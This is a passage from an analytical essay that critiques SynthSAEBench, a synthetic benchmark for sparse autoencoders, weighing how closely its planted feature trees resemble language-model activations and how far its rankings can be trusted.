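Small differences between SAEs deserve particular caution. The tests' rankings had an average correlation of +0.44 when Chanin compared SAEs that differed greatly, but +0.08 for the Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in their number of prefixes. The MP-SAE's large deficit on GPT-2 is therefore more credible than any small gap between the Tree and Matryoshka SAEs.

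Chanin did not audit the absorption score, reasoning that it diagnoses one fault and doesn't measure overall quality. Yet the case for Matryoshka and Tree SAEs depends heavily on that score. Synthetic data with a planted tree would be a good way to check it. An experimenter could train a probe for each parent feature, follow the score's usual steps, and compare the result with the true rate at which the parent's latent fails to activate. Synthetic activations don't feed into a model, so the probe's output would have to replace the model's answer in the ablation step.

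The evidence is also partly circular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SynthSAEBench is realistic partly because it reproduces results from SAEBench, and Chanin's audit uses SynthSAEBench to decide which SAEBench tests to trust. The spelling task avoids this problem because its labels come from the words themselves and its ablations measure an effect on the model.

### How closely the planted data resemble a language model

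Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five results on language models that SynthSAEBench reproduces. Two are the results for Matryoshka SAEs and MP-SAEs. The other three are the gap between SAEs and supervised probes, the effect of L0 on precision and recall, and the nearly equal performance of BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

This list is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Researchers had reported these results before the benchmark existed, so the benchmark reproduced them rather than predicted them. The effect of L0 would probably appear with almost any sparse data. The Matryoshka result may be partly due to prefixes that happen to fit the planted trees. The MP-SAE result is the most persuasive, because the design of the data doesn't obviously put that method at a disadvantage, and the simpler planted tree had produced the opposite result.

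The team also estimates that the synthetic features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. This match is weak evidence of how many features a model has, because the overlap grows slowly with the number of features. For random directions in 2,304 dimensions, a feature's largest overlap with any other averages about 0.10 with a million features and 0.13 with a billion.

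The number of features matters far more for width. An SAE with 32,768 latents would have about one latent for every 30 features if a language model had a million features, and one for every 30,000 if it had a billion. SynthSAEBench has one for every four, so it could understate hedging considerably, depending on how common and how strong the missing features are.

The shape of the trees in SynthSAEBench is also a guess. Every parent has four children, whereas a feature like "starts with S" has a great many, most of them rare. Under the earlier formulas, a tree with hundreds of rare children might show less hedging towards each child but just as much absorption, which would change the best weights for a Matryoshka SAE.

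Some features may not be single directions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* starts from evidence that language models have nonlinear and multi-dimensional features as well as hierarchical ones. For instance, a model could represent the time of day as a position on a circle. An SAE that uses one latent at a time would have to cover the circle with separate directions. Eight evenly spaced latents would miss up to 15% of a point's squared length, and 16 would miss up to 4%, so a wider SAE would keep adding latents to the circle. This would look like feature splitting although there is no parent or child, and there would be no correct list of directions for computing MCC.

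One possible defence of the MP-SAE is that a benchmark with only linear features can't measure how well a method handles curved ones. The MP-SAE also scored poorly on activations from GPT-2 and Gemma, which contain whatever curved features those models have. But the spelling test relies on a linear probe for each letter, so it wouldn't measure this ability either.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge most of these gaps, and add that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include. They propose building generators for curved features and other geometries, then checking which one produces SAE training behaviour most like that on language models. In their tests, the main ranking held when they varied overlap, correlations, firing rates and tree depth. This is reassuring for anyone who doesn't know the right settings, but it also means that agreement with language models can't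 be used to identify those settings.

### A minimum test

The main reply to these doubts is that a synthetic benchmark can be useful without closely resembling a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call theirs a lower-bound test, because a method that can't find features even when they are linear by construction is unlikely to find them in a language model.

They also use this argument against the common excuse that SAEs do badly on language models because the models' features aren't really linear. The features in SynthSAEBench are linear, and still no SAE recovers them all. This shows that the SAEs' own faults are enough to cause failure, though not that they are the only cause. An SAE that solved the benchmark might still struggle with curved features.

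The argument works only if the synthetic data are easier than real activations in every respect that matters to the method. Linear features make them easier, but the trees in SynthSAEBench encourage absorption, because parent features rarely fire alone and a child's strength depends on its parent's. If parents in language models fire alone more often or vary more independently, a method could fail the benchmark and still be useful. Before rejecting a method, a researcher should find out which benchmark setting makes it fail and whether real features are likely to share that setting.

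The MP-SAE is the best example so far of the test working. Its success on the small tree also shows that passing the test can mean little when the data are too easy.

A good result on SynthSAEBench is harder to interpret. The modified Matryoshka SAE in *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* matched the supervised probes there, but the AI agent had tuned it on that benchmark. A commenter on the post was still awaiting results on a language model. The spelling task would be a good first check. If the improvements are real, the new SAE should have a lower absorption rate than an ordinary Matryoshka SAE of the same width and L0, and its letter latents should come closer to the linear probes.
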